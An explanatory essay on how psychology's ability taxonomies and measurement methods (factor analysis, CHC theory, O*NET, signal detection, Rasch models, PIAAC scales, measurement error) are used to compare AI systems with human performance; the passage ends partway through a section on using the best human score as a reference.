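# Measuring machines against human ability: how psychology's performance scales are used to judge and forecast AI

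## What is being compared: human abilities and how psychology divides them

Comparison with human ability is one way to describe how far artificial intelligence (AI) has progressed. The commoner way is the benchmark, a fixed set of problems on which developers report the share that their system gets right. Benchmark scores are good for ranking systems against each other. They give an outsider little idea of what a system could do in a hospital or a warehouse, and the OECD, in *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*, argues that the connection is unclear even to AI researchers. (The OECD is the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries.)

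The comparative method is used to assess how close a machine has come to matching human abilities, and in which respects. A researcher takes a list of human abilities from psychology, finds out how well people perform on each, and compares the machine's performance with theirs. The result depends heavily on which abilities are listed. For example, if the list leaves out movement, the comparison cannot show that robots are clumsy.

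The economist Stuart Elliott did much to shape the present method, at the US National Research Council and later at the OECD. The National Academies' *Promising New Data and Research Methods* describes his 2007 pilot study, which compared computers with people in language, reasoning, vision and movement. He told his audience it was time to examine the possibility "of computers being able to do effectively all human skills". He used the same four areas in *Projecting the Impact of Information Technology on Work and Skills* (2017). In 2025 the OECD published the AI Capability Indicators, nine scales with a similar purpose.

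### Tasks and abilities

A task is a particular piece of work, such as booking a table, grasping a lettuce or driving a car through traffic. An ability is a lasting capacity that affects how well a person performs many tasks. O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, defines abilities as "enduring attributes of the individual that influence performance".

Most tasks draw on several abilities at once. In *Anticipating a Luddite Revival*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology, Elliott sorted research reports from 2003 to 2012 into four areas, based on the abilities the systems displayed. Driving appeared in three of the areas because a driver has to see other vehicles, decide how to respond to them, and steer.

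Labour economists have moved from asking which occupations a technology will affect to asking which tasks. The OECD calls this a major innovation but declines to base a measure of AI on it, partly because a modern economy contains thousands or tens of thousands of distinct work tasks, too many to keep track of, while basic abilities are relatively few. Tasks also combine abilities. If a task needs sight, judgement and dexterity, and a new technique improves only sight, a list of the tasks that machines can now do is a poor guide to which abilities have improved.

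Elliott favoured abilities because many jobs require the same ones. If computers can recognise speech and do simple reasoning, he argued, we can expect them to take over some of the work of both telephone operators and receptionists. He also described two ways the argument could fail. An analyst may overlook something the job requires, such as the large amount of common sense a receptionist uses when a caller asks for something unexpected. Or engineers may reorganise the work so that the human ability no longer matters, as with the cotton gin, which removes seeds from cotton without the fine finger movements people once used to pick them out.

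The error in the receptionist example makes a machine look readier for the job than it is, while the error in the cotton gin example makes it look less ready. A comparison of abilities is therefore most informative about machines that do the work in roughly the way people do, and it can become misleading whenever an engineer finds a shortcut.

### How factor analysis finds an ability

Psychologists cannot observe verbal ability directly, so they infer it, like other abilities, from how test scores correlate across people. They do this with factor analysis, and most lists of human abilities draw on it at least in part.

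Suppose, for example, that several hundred adults take four tests. Two are verbal, covering vocabulary and reading, and two are spatial. In the paper-folding test, people look at a folded sheet with a hole punched through it and work out where the holes will be when it is unfolded. In the painted-block test, they imagine painting a wooden block red and cutting it into 27 equal cubes, three along each edge, then say how many cubes have exactly one red side (six). The analyst computes the correlation between each pair of tests, which is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely the two sets of scores rise and fall together.

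| | Vocabulary | Reading | Paper folding | Painted block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| Reading | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| Paper folding | 0.36 | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| Painted block | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.48 | 1.00 |

The two verbal tests correlate strongly with each other (0.72), and the two spatial tests correlate less strongly (0.48). Correlations between the verbal and spatial tests are lower, from 0.24 to 0.36. Judged by eye, this pattern suggests two abilities, one verbal and one spatial.

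The analyst can check this by testing a simpler explanation, that a single unobserved quality, called a *factor*, accounts for the correlations among all four tests. Each test would then have a *loading*, its correlation with the factor, and the correlation between any two tests would equal the product of their loadings. Multiplying the two within-pair correlations would therefore give the product of all four loadings, and so would multiplying two cross-pair correlations that together involve all four tests. In the table, the first product is 0.72 × 0.48, or about 0.35, and the second is 0.36 × 0.24, or about 0.09. The first is four times the second, so no set of loadings on a single factor can reproduce the table.

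Two factors can reproduce all six correlations exactly. Vocabulary and reading have loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 on one factor, paper folding and painted blocks have loadings of 0.8 and 0.6 on the other, and the two factors correlate at 0.5. The correlation between vocabulary and reading is then 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and the correlation between vocabulary and paper folding is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.36. Real data never fit this neatly, so software searches for the loadings that come closest.

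The two factors correlate at 0.5, so people who are good with words tend to be fairly good with shapes. To account for this, the analyst may add a general factor above both. If it affects both equally, it accounts for half of the variation in each, and therefore for about 40% of the differences between people in vocabulary and 18% in the painted-block test. Kyllonen's *Taxonomy of cognitive abilities and measures for assessing artificial intelligence* puts the general factor's share at 30 to 70% for real tests. The basis for a general factor is that scores on cognitive tests of every kind correlate positively with one another, as Charles Spearman noticed in 1904.

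Factor analysis produces columns of numbers, and an analyst has to name the factors. The analyst looks at which tests load on a factor, decides that they all involve words, and names it "verbal". The analysis can also find only what the tests sampled, so if none of the four tests had been spatial, no spatial factor could have appeared.

A more important limit for machines is that factor analysis relies on differences between people, so it cannot detect abilities in which people hardly differ. Almost every sighted adult can tell a cup from a shoe, so a test of that skill would give nearly everyone full marks and correlate with nothing, yet recognising objects was a hard problem in computer vision for decades. In a chapter for the OECD, the psychologist Phillip Ackerman calls mainstream ability assessment "fundamentally mismatched" with the question of whether machines can replace people, because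 psychologists developed it to predict how individuals will differ in learning and work. In *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities*, José Hernández-Orallo started from reviews of human and AI taxonomies and drew up a taxonomy of 14 abilities for characterising AI systems.

### The three layers of CHC theory

Spearman thought that one general factor, plus a factor specific to each test, explained his data quite well. In the 1930s Louis Thurstone gave a broader set of tests to a larger group of college students and found seven narrower factors, including verbal comprehension, spatial visualisation and perceptual speed. Later analysts showed that the two results were compatible. Raymond Cattell and John Horn separated *fluid* ability, which people use on unfamiliar problems, from *crystallised* ability, the knowledge they gain from schooling and culture. Horn's later work extended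 the scheme to eight broad abilities. John Carroll reanalysed 460 datasets from almost a century of research and published a three-layer model in 1993. Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory combines his model with Cattell and Horn's.

The top layer of CHC holds general ability, which psychologists write as *g*. The middle layer holds the broad abilities, and the bottom layer holds more than 80 narrow ones. Fluid reasoning, for example, is a broad ability that covers the narrow abilities of induction, deduction and quantitative reasoning. A typical test of induction is a matrix puzzle, in which people work out the rule behind an arrangement of figures and pick the missing one. Comprehension-knowledge, the current name for crystallised ability, covers vocabulary and reading. Testers may measure retrieval fluency by asking people for as many words as possible that start with S and end with N. The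 usual list of broad abilities also includes visual processing, auditory processing, working memory, learning efficiency and processing speed.

*General Ability Level Moderates Cognitive–Achievement Relations for Mathematics* gives about eight broad abilities. *Cognitive–Mathematics Relations*, a meta-analysis, gives 17. *The Precipitous Decline in Reasoning and Other Key Abilities with Age* also gives 17, but notes that three of them, such as tactile processing, are unconfirmed. The versions differ mostly on less central abilities, and all of them cover verbal knowledge, reasoning, memory, spatial thinking and speed.

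In psychology's classification of human abilities, "visual processing" means spatial ability, such as folding paper in the mind or finding a figure hidden in a pattern. Elliott uses "vision" to mean recognising objects and where they are, which is closer to what a roboticist means by the word. A person's percentile on a paper-folding test doesn't indicate how well a camera system will spot a pallet.

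### How well the evidence supports CHC

In 2019 the journal *Applied Measurement in Education* published a special issue of critiques of CHC. Kyllonen summarises five complaints. The theory includes too many abilities with little justification, and researchers should replicate them with tests other than the Woodcock-Johnson, the commercial battery developed alongside it. It gives too little weight to the general factor, which often explains more of a test score than the broad ability does. Its treatment of mental speed has fallen behind research on the subject. It ranks quantitative ability too low, as mathematical prodigies suggest. It also groups recalling facts with producing new ideas, although the two are different.

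Some critics also say the evidence for the theory is circular. The Woodcock-Johnson tests were designed to match the theory, and researchers then used people's scores on those tests to confirm it.

Kevin McGrew, who helped write the battery and is the theory's leading expositor, replied in *Carroll's Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years* (2023). He concedes that the charge had some merit in the early years but calls it "now moot", because CHC now belongs to both intelligence researchers and applied testers. His best evidence is a joint analysis of six intelligence batteries, with more than 3,900 people, which supported the CHC classification of 65 out of 66 subtests. The description matches *Beyond individual intelligence tests* (Caemmerer, Keith and Reynolds, 2020), which drew its sample of nearly 4,000 children and adolescents aged 6 to 18 from six tests.

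This answers the complaint about a single battery, but it is a weaker answer to the complaint about circularity. McGrew himself says that CHC became the basis of most major individually administered intelligence tests, and tests designed to a common plan should show that plan when they are analysed together. Good fit also doesn't rule out other models. Wendy Johnson and Thomas Bouchard's model, which has verbal, perceptual and image-rotation factors under the general one, has fitted some datasets better than CHC. Johnson did not claim that this settled the question in its favour, and Kyllonen quotes her remark that "factor analysis spits back at us only what we put into it".

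Horn and Carroll, two of the three psychologists for whom Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory is named, disagreed about *g*, or general ability. Horn held that it was a statistical abstraction that corresponded to nothing in the brain. Carroll thought it might reflect some biological property that makes processing faster and more efficient, though he acknowledged that it could be a mathematical artefact. Another tradition, dating to Godfrey Thomson in 1916, explains the positive correlations between tests without any general ability. On this account, each test draws on a sample of many small mental connections, and any two tests share some of them. McGrew now recommends speaking of CHC theories, in the plural.

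The dispute over *g* is partly about whether separate scores are worth reporting, because a single total already predicts so much in people. We can't assume that a single total would predict as much for a machine. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-5 full marks for mathematics and none for storing long-term memories, a combination no one would expect in a healthy adult. The critics' case against reporting many separate abilities is therefore weaker for machines than for schoolchildren. Their objection that the justification is thin applies equally to machines, and most strongly to schemes that give each broad ability equal weight.

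### Fleishman's taxonomy and O*NET

Carroll left movement and touch out of his survey because he was interested in cognition, but the psychologist Edwin Fleishman was interested in work, much of which is physical. According to the test vendor I/O Solutions, in *Fleishmans Taxonomy of Human Abilities* (2017), he collected the cognitive, perceptual, psychomotor and physical abilities that earlier research had identified, refined them to make them more useful for describing tasks, and merged them into one list. Many of those abilities came from factor analysis (Fleishman had himself published a taxonomy of psychomotor abilities in 1954), but the final list also depended on what was useful for describing jobs.

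O*NET took over his approach. Its list has 52 abilities in four groups:

- 21 cognitive abilities, such as written comprehension, inductive reasoning, memorisation and selective attention
- 10 psychomotor abilities, which concern manipulating and controlling objects
- 9 physical abilities, which concern strength, endurance, flexibility, balance and coordination
- 12 sensory abilities, which concern seeing, hearing and the perception of speech

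The definitions are plain enough for a job analyst to apply. O*NET's *Browse by Abilities*, for instance, defines static strength as the ability to exert maximum muscle force to lift, push, pull or carry objects. Most of O*NET's information comes from surveys of people who hold the jobs, but trained analysts rate the level of each ability that an occupation requires, because some workers find the concepts hard to grasp. The cognitive part of the list largely agrees with CHC. The list doesn't include emotional intelligence or collaboration, and Kyllonen proposes adding both to any framework for AI.

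The physical half of the list matters because many jobs depend on it. When Elliott wrote his magazine article, construction, maintenance, production, food service and personal service made up 30% of US employment. A scheme that covers only mental abilities describes little of what those jobs require.

### What experiments and patients add

Experimental cognitive psychologists divide the mind by changing the conditions of a task, for instance by adding a distraction or a delay before recall, and seeing which performances suffer, rather than by looking at which people score high on which tests. Kyllonen notes that these laboratory tasks tend to be simpler than the factor analysts' tests, because psychologists design them for narrower purposes, and that they mostly measure response times and recall.

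Patients with brain damage provide another kind of evidence. If the damage destroys one ability and spares another, the two must depend on at least partly separate processes. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper by Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), relies on such findings. It cites, among other works, a 1980 report by Neal Cohen and Larry Squire, whose amnesic patients learned and retained the skill of reading mirror-reversed words despite their impaired memory for facts and events. The paper therefore lists procedural memory (knowing how to do things) separately from semantic memory (knowing facts) and episodic memory (recalling particular events). For a similar reason, it distinguishes perceiving edges and colours from recognising objects.

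The two traditions produce different lists of abilities, and attention is the clearest example. Experimenters have studied it as a separate function for decades, but CHC has no broad ability for it. *How do we measure attention?* points out that the word appears in many places in the CHC hierarchy, under fluid reasoning, working memory and processing speed, as if attention were a property of many subsystems. The paper describes the relation between CHC and cognitive psychology as "not clear". The mismatch is understandable, because factor analysis groups abilities by how they vary across people. If a process is distinct in the brain but varies from person to person in step with several others, an experiment will separate it and a factor analysis will not.

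Neither method has priority when the subject is a machine. There is no reason to expect an AI system to show the same correlations between abilities as a human population, and it has no hippocampus, so researchers can't study the effects of damage to one. Psychology still provides a list of abilities worth checking and a century of tests for them.

### Four lists side by side

The schemes researchers use for AI draw on these traditions to different degrees. Elliott started from O*NET. The OECD worked with a core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment experts, and later with 25 reviewers. Hendrycks and colleagues, with McGrew among the co-authors, derived ten domains from CHC. Burnell and colleagues drew more widely on psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science and arrived at ten faculties. They regard eight as building blocks and the other two, problem solving and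 social cognition, as combinations of those eight. The table sorts the entries of all four schemes under Elliott's headings.

| | Elliott: four areas | OECD: nine indicators | Hendrycks and colleagues: ten domains | Burnell and colleagues: ten faculties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Language: understanding speech, speaking, reading, writing | Language | Reading and writing; speech within auditory processing | No faculty of its own; comprehension under perception, production under generation |
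| Reasoning | Reasoning: noticing a problem, applying rules, forming new ones | Problem solving; metacognition and critical thinking | On-the-spot reasoning; mathematics | Reasoning; problem solving; planning under executive functions |
| Vision | Vision: recognising objects, their features and their position | Vision | Visual processing | Visual perception, under perception |
| Movement | Movement: spatial orientation, coordination, movement control, balance | Manipulation; robotic intelligence | None | Motor control, one entry under generation |
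| Outside the four areas | None | Social interaction; creativity; knowledge, learning and memory | General knowledge; working memory; long-term memory storage; long-term memory retrieval; speed; the rest of auditory processing | Attention; learning; memory; metacognition; social cognition; the rest of executive functions |

Elliott's list is the shortest because he discarded 30 of O*NET's 52 abilities, those in which he believed computers already surpassed people in 2007. He grouped the remaining 22 into the four areas. This suited a forecast of which jobs would be automated next, but the list is not a full inventory of human ability, and it relies on a judgement about computers that should have been checked. At the workshop, the sociologist Kenneth Spenner questioned whether O*NET's abilities were the right measure to use at all. He suggested that industrial-organisational psychologists,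 who study people at work, weigh them against O*NET's measures of skills and knowledge. Elliott himself noted that he had left out the social and emotional side of work, which is a large part of a schoolteacher's job.

The OECD's nine indicators fill that gap with scales for social interaction and creativity, and two of them cover movement. However, the OECD calls the scales a beta version and lists overlap between capabilities among the problems it still has to manage. Problem solving and critical thinking, for instance, might overlap.

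Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out motor skill and touch because they want to measure the mind "rather than the quality of its actuators or sensors". The closest they come to including movement is pointer fluency, the speed and accuracy of moving a virtual mouse, which they classify under speed. Their decision follows Carroll's and is defensible for a definition of general *intelligence*. But the mind and its actuators are harder to separate than their wording implies. Catching a ball, for example, requires predicting where it will be and correcting the hand on the way, and those abilities are hard to attribute to the hand.

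Burnell and colleagues' taxonomy covers movement only briefly. It divides visual perception into 13 entries, from light detection to reading comprehension, but gives motor control a single line, "the ability to control a body or robotic actuators", beside computer control and tool use. O*NET lists 19 psychomotor and physical abilities in the same area. Because motor control falls under generation, which also includes text and speech, a system that writes well but cannot pick up a cup could still get a respectable generation score, depending on how evaluators combine the parts. Burnell and colleagues mention touch, smell and temperature as possibly useful but do not develop them. They also discuss creativity and processing speed but make neither a faculty, because creativity is very hard to judge objectively and speed depends partly on hardware.

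Leaving memory out of a test of AI can hide a serious weakness. Kyllonen, writing for the OECD project, thought that such a test might well omit memory, because it had not been shown to predict educational outcomes in its own right and technology was reducing the need to memorise arbitrary strings. Hendrycks and colleagues gave memory three of their ten domains, and found the worst deficit of the systems they tested in one of these, long-term memory storage.

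Even when two schemes use the same term, they can group different abilities under it. Hendrycks and colleagues classify theory of mind, the capacity to work out what another person believes or wants, as part of reasoning, while Burnell and colleagues classify it as part of social cognition. A chatbot that misjudges what its user knows would therefore lose marks for reasoning under the first scheme and for social cognition under the second.

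## How a human performance level is measured

To compare a machine with people on some ability, researchers first need a measure of how well people perform. This usually begins as a count of correct answers. Traub and Rowley (1991), writing about test reliability, point out that a score of 49 is exact as a count of correct answers. It is less certain as a measure of ability, because the same person might have scored 46 or 52 with different questions or on another day. The count also means little until we know how other people did or what the questions required.

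### Position among people, and what a person can do

A performance level can be *norm-referenced* or *criterion-referenced*. A norm-referenced level gives a person's position among other people. In *Popham on the Types of Test*, W. James Popham, a specialist in educational measurement, describes the comparison group as people who took the same test earlier. A criterion-referenced level describes what the person can do, regardless of how many others can do it.

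Suppose a vocabulary test has 100 questions. The norm sample, meaning the people whose results define what is high or low, averages 50 correct answers with a standard deviation (SD) of 15. The SD measures how widely scores spread around the mean. A person who gets 71 right has a standard score of

z = (x − mean) / SD = (71 − 50) / 15 = 1.4

If scores follow the bell-shaped normal curve, 92% of the norm sample scored lower, which puts this person at the 92nd percentile. Intelligence tests usually rescale the result to a mean of 100 and an SD of 15, so a z of 1.4 becomes an IQ of 121.

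The percentile depends on whom the researcher includes in the norm sample. If university graduates average 65 on the same test with an SD of 12, a machine with 71 correct answers is half an SD above their mean, at the 69th percentile. The same score could rank at the 92nd percentile in a different sample.

Percentiles also compress differences near the top. Moving from the mean to one SD above raises a person from the 50th percentile to the 84th, but moving from two SDs above to three adds only about two percentile points. About one person in 32,000 scores four or more SDs above the mean. A norm sample of a few thousand will probably include nobody that good, so norms are least informative about machines that outperform almost everyone.

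ASCD's *Criterion-Referenced Measurement* traces the other kind of level, the criterion-referenced kind, to a 1963 article by Glaser, a professor at the University of Pittsburgh who had tested bomber-crew trainees by norm-referenced methods during the Second World War. He questioned whether such methods suited instruction that worked. A trainee's rank hardly matters if everyone has learned to do the job, and ranking first doesn't show that a trainee can do it. Criterion-referenced tests often have a cut score, such as the pass mark in a driving test. A glossary from Ohio University defines a cut score as a point on the scale at which testers begin to report or act on scores differently.

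The two kinds of level can differ widely. Most people cannot multiply eight-digit numbers in their heads, so a machine could reach the 92nd percentile on that task and still be wrong most of the time. A machine that can tell a cup from a shoe 98% of the time might rank below almost the whole norm sample. The criterion-referenced result is usually more useful for deciding whether to use the machine, while the position among people matters more for estimating how many workers can do better than it.

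### Thresholds, sensitivity and reaction time

Psychologists who study the senses often measure performance in physical units. To find out how faint a patch of light a person can see, an experimenter might show the patch several hundred times, at several contrasts, on the left or right of a screen. Each time, the person says which side it was on. Someone who sees nothing will be right half the time by guessing. Suppose the person is right on 52% of trials at a contrast of 0.5%, on 60% at 1%, on 75% at 2%, on 93% at 4% and on nearly all trials at 8%. Plotting these percentages against contrast gives an S-shaped curve called the *psychometric function*.

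The *detection threshold* is the contrast at which the curve reaches a chosen percentage of correct answers. With two options, experimenters often choose 75%, halfway between guessing and a perfect score, which puts this person's threshold at 2% contrast. Choosing 90% would give a higher threshold for the same person, so thresholds are comparable only when experimenters use the same convention. A camera system can take the same test and get a threshold in the same units, without a norm sample. The test is also unlikely to become too easy, because the experimenter can always make the patch fainter.

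Other detection tasks require a yes-or-no answer. An airport screener, for example, looks at X-ray images and decides whether each bag contains a knife. The *hit rate* is the share of bags with a knife that the screener flags, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of bags without a knife that the screener flags. Measuring performance requires both rates, because a screener could find every knife by flagging every bag.

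Signal detection theory separates the ability to tell the two kinds of bag apart from the willingness to answer yes. It treats each image as producing some amount of evidence for a knife, which varies from bag to bag along a normal curve. Bags with knives produce more evidence on average, and the screener says yes whenever the evidence passes some cut-off. The sensitivity index, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations:

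d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z(p) is the standard score with a proportion p of the normal curve below it. If a screener flags 84% of the bags with knives and 31% of the harmless ones, z(0.84) is 0.99 and z(0.31) is −0.50, so d′ is 0.99 − (−0.50) = 1.49. A second screener flags 69% of the bags with knives and 16% of the harmless ones, so d′ is 0.50 − (−0.99), which is also 1.49. The two screeners are equally good at telling the bags apart, but the first raises the alarm more readily, so hit rates alone would make the first look much better.

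This correction is particularly useful for machines, because a developer can move a detector's cut-off with a single setting. The formula assumes that evidence varies equally for both kinds of bag, which is not always true. It also gives no finite score for a perfect record, since z(1) is infinite, so analysts have to adjust the counts slightly or collect more trials.

Reaction time is the interval between a signal and the response, normally measured in milliseconds. People can respond faster if they accept more mistakes. Suppose one person averages 450 milliseconds with 85% of answers right, and another averages 600 milliseconds with 95% right. We can't tell who is better until we know how accurate each would be at the same speed. An experimenter can find out by imposing several deadlines and plotting accuracy against time for each person.

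Researchers can also fit a model of the decision. In Roger Ratcliff's diffusion model, noisy evidence accumulates until it reaches one of two boundaries, each representing an answer. The rate of accumulation reflects how well the person processes the signal, and the distance between the boundaries reflects how cautious the person is. Moving the boundaries apart makes answers slower and more accurate. For aimed movements, Fitts's law relates the time needed to the target's distance and size. Because a computer's response time also depends on its hardware, a speed comparison should report accuracy and the equipment used along with the time.

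### Putting people and questions on one scale

The percentage of correct answers mixes up two things, how able the test-taker is and how hard the questions are. Item response theory separates them. Its simplest version is the Rasch model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. It gives every person an ability and every question, or *item*, a difficulty, both on the same scale, and relates them by the formula

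P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

If a person's ability is one unit above an item's difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 1 / (1 + exp(−1)) = 1 / 1.37, or 0.73. Only the difference between the two numbers matters:

| Ability minus difficulty | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a correct answer | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.88 |

Each one-unit increase in the difference between ability and difficulty multiplies the odds of success by about 2.72. The odds are even when the difference is zero and 2.72 to 1, a 73% chance of success, when it is one. The natural logarithm of the odds therefore equals ability minus difficulty. Subtracting a person's log-odds on a hard item from their log-odds on an easy one cancels out the person's ability and leaves the difference in difficulty between the items. Similarly, the item's difficulty cancels out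 when we compare two people on the same item. Analysts can therefore compare the difficulty of items using groups that differ in ability, and compare the ability of people who answered different items, provided that enough items or people link the groups.

The method is attractive for machines because it can compare a system with people who answered entirely different questions. Suppose earlier testing on people has placed ten items on the scale, five with difficulty 0 and five with difficulty 2, and a system gets five of the ten right. Under the Rasch model, the best estimate of its ability is the value at which the expected number of correct answers equals the actual number. At an ability of 1, the probability of a correct answer is 0.73 for each easier item and 0.27 for each harder one. The expected number is then 5 × 0.73 + 5 × 0.27 = 5, so the estimate is 1. A person who got half of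 ten other items right, all with difficulty 1, would also have an estimated ability of 1.

The estimate is meaningful only if the items that are hard for people are also hard for the system. If the system gets all five hard items right and all five easy ones wrong, its total is still five and its estimated ability is still 1, but under the model that pattern has a probability of about 1 in 500,000. The opposite pattern, with every easy item right and every hard one wrong, has a probability of about 4%. Totals alone don't show this difference, so placing a machine on a human scale requires checking its answers item by item.

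If a system answers every item correctly, the analyst can also give only a lower bound on its ability, because any higher ability would fit the same answers. Harder items would solve this, but their difficulty is hard to establish when very few people can answer them.

Chess has used a similar scale for decades, with opponents in place of test items. The difference between two players' Elo ratings predicts their results, and a lead of about 174 points gives the stronger player an expected score of 0.73, just as a lead of one unit does on the Rasch scale. Programs and people can share the scale as long as they play each other. If they stop, no games link the two sets of ratings, which may no longer be comparable.

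### How PIAAC builds its scale

The OECD's Survey of Adult Skills (PIAAC) applies item response theory to whole populations. The 2023 round covered about 160,000 adults in 31 countries and economies, according to the OECD's *Relationship of the Survey of Adult Skills*. It tests literacy, numeracy and *adaptive problem solving*, which means reaching a goal while the situation changes.

The OECD's *The methodology of the 2023 Survey of Adult Skills* describes how people take the test. The target population is everyone aged 16 to 65 living in the country outside institutions. An interviewer asks background questions, then stays in the room while the respondent works alone on a tablet, with no time limit. A short opening test of eight literacy and eight numeracy items sorts respondents by level. Software then picks sets of items for most of those who go on to the main literacy and numeracy tests,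 based on their earlier answers and background, such as education. Each person takes only two of the three subjects.

Two respondents may therefore see very different questions, so their percentages of correct answers cannot be compared. PIAAC's statisticians place respondents on one scale using a model that extends Rasch's by letting items differ in how sharply they separate stronger from weaker respondents. Individual results are rough because each person answers few items, but the survey tests many people, so it describes a country much better than a person.

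The scale runs from 0 to 500. The OECD's *Reporting the results of the 2023 Survey of Adult Skills* confirms that someone whose score equals an item's difficulty has a 67% chance of completing it. A person who scores 300 in literacy has a 67% chance of completing an item of difficulty 300, a 95% chance at 250 and a 28% chance at 350.

The figure of 67% is a convention. In the Rasch model, an item's difficulty is the ability at which people succeed half the time, and a 67% rule would place every item 0.71 units higher on the scale. PIAAC's predecessors used 80%, which puts items higher still. The OECD's *Relationship between the level of descriptors* explains that PIAAC changed the figure to match the approach of PISA, the OECD's test of school students. A literacy item called "Summer Streets" is at 350 points under the 67% rule and would be at 369 under the 80% rule. People's scores don't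 change, so an adult with 360 points is above the item under the 67% rule and below it under the 80% rule, with the same chance of getting it right. The same would apply to a machine, so any claim that it has reached an item's level needs to include the success rate used to place the item.

The OECD divides the literacy scale into six levels. Adults with fewer than 176 points are below Level 1. Levels 1 to 4 are each 50 points wide, and Level 5 starts at 376. A person at the bottom of a level can expect to complete about half of that level's tasks, and a person in the middle about 67%.

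One Level 1 task, with a difficulty of 215, shows part of a brochure about renting electric bicycles from stations around a city, each with several bases. The respondent has to find the total number of bases in the city. The text states this number explicitly, but it has no headings and contains several other numbers. A Level 4 task, with a difficulty of 362, uses an article about pedalling under a desk while working and a blog where four users describe their experience. The respondent has to pick the statement that one of the bloggers and the director of the study would both agree with. Some wrong options fit only one of these two people, or a different blogger, so finding a matching phrase is not enough.

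Levels defined in this way are criterion-referenced, but PIAAC also tests representative samples, so its results show what share of people reach each level. Elliott used both kinds of information in *Artificial Intelligence, Robots, and Work*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology. A typical Level 3 question presented a website about international calls and asked when to use a particular calling code. A Level 4 question presented short descriptions of several books on genetically modified food and asked which book found fault with the arguments on both sides. In the 2012 results, half of US working-age adults were at Level 2 or below and could not reliably answer either question, while only 12% were at Level 4 or 5.

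This information shows what a machine's level means for the workforce. Elliott argued that a computer that reads at Level 1 threatens few workers, because few adults read that badly, but one that reads at Level 3 threatens many more, because few adults read better. That is why he chose PIAAC's questions to compare computers with workers in *Computers and the Future of Skill Demand* (2017).

The scale is weakest at the top. The OECD states that the literacy test provides no direct information on what adults at Level 5 can do, mainly because the hardest tasks would have taken too long. It partly inferred its description of Level 5 from the hardest tasks at Level 4. The average adult scores far below Level 5. ACS, Slovenia's institute for adult education, quotes OECD averages of 260 points for literacy, 263 for numeracy and 251 for adaptive problem solving. However, the top of the scale is the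 part that matters for judging a machine that reads better than most adults.

### How much error a score contains

Classical test theory divides an observed score into a true score and an error. Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, define the true score as the average a person would get over many repetitions of the measurement. This isn't necessarily the person's real ability, a point Harvill (1991) quotes from the psychologist Julian Stanley in *Standard Error of Measurement*. For example, if slow reading lowers someone's marks in every arithmetic test, it lowers their true score too.

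*Reliability* is the share of the variation in observed scores that comes from variation in true scores. A reliability of 1 means there is no random error, and 0 means there is nothing else. The *standard error of measurement* (SEM) expresses the error in the units of the test:

SEM = SD × √(1 − reliability)

If the vocabulary test has a reliability of 0.91, its standard error of measurement is 15 × √0.09, or 4.5 correct answers. A person with a true score of 71 would score between 66.5 and 75.5 on about two-thirds of occasions. Those scores correspond to the 86th and 96th percentiles of the original norm sample, so reporting only "the 92nd percentile" overstates the precision of the result.

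Harvill warns that it is only approximately true that someone who scores 71 has a two-thirds chance of a true score between 66.5 and 75.5. People with high scores have had good luck more often than bad, so the best estimate of their true score is closer to the mean than the score they got. The usual correction multiplies the score's distance from the mean by the test's reliability, which here gives 50 + 0.91 × 21, or about 69.

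Longer tests are more precise. Harvill cites Frederic Lord's finding, from 50 tests, that the standard error of measurement (SEM) of a moderately difficult test is roughly 0.45 times the square root of the number of questions. That is 4.5 answers on a 100-question test and 9 on a 400-question test, so the error falls from 4.5% of the test to about 2.3%.

Measurement error also changes along the scale, which a single SEM does not show. Harvill reports a study by Feldt, Steffen and Gupta in which the SEM of raw scores peaked in the middle of the range and was often more than twice its lowest value. For a person with a 50% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, the SEM is 5 correct answers. For a person with a 95% chance on each question, it is only 2.2. The pattern reverses on the Rasch scale, where the standard error is 0.20 units at 50% and 0.46 at 95%, because near the ceiling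 a large gain in ability adds only a few correct answers. An AI system that scores above 90% may therefore have a very stable score on a test that measures its ability imprecisely.

Reliability figures from people do not carry over to machines either. The vocabulary test is reliable partly because people's vocabularies differ so much. Suppose ten leading AI systems take it, and their scores have an SD of only 5 while the SEM is still 4.5. The reliability among those systems is then 1 − (4.5 / 5)², or 0.19, so the test would rank them poorly even though it ranks people well.

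An estimate of reliability also depends on what counts as a repetition. Lee and Harris stress that the investigator must decide whether it involves new questions, new occasions or new raters, and that a coefficient computed from one sitting will usually overstate reliability if occasions matter. The same choice arises with machines. Running a chatbot ten times on the same 100 words shows how much its answers vary from run to run, but not how well it would do on another 100 words.

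The human reference score has its own errors, which come from how people are sampled and who responds. In *PIAAC Cycle 2 Methodology and Technical Notes* (2024), the US National Center for Education Statistics (NCES) reports a US response rate of 28%. Interviewers got 50% of households to answer the initial questions, and 56% of the people selected from those households to complete the interview. People who responded at the first attempt scored 12 to 14 points below the final average, about a quarter of a PIAAC level. By the fourth attempt, the running average was within a point of the final one. The repeated attempts evidently removed some bias, and NCES also weighted the results to match the population. But nobody knows how the people who never responded would have scored, so a machine's lead of a few points over the average American doesn't mean much.

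### Why the best human score is a poor reference point

The highest score in a sample is a poor measure of the limit of human performance because it depends on how many people took the test. If scores follow a normal curve, the best of 100 people will on average be 2.5 SDs above the mean, the best of 1,000 about 3.2, and the best of 10,000 nearly 3.9. The same machine could therefore beat the best person in a small study and lose to the best in a larger one, even if both studies sampled the same population.

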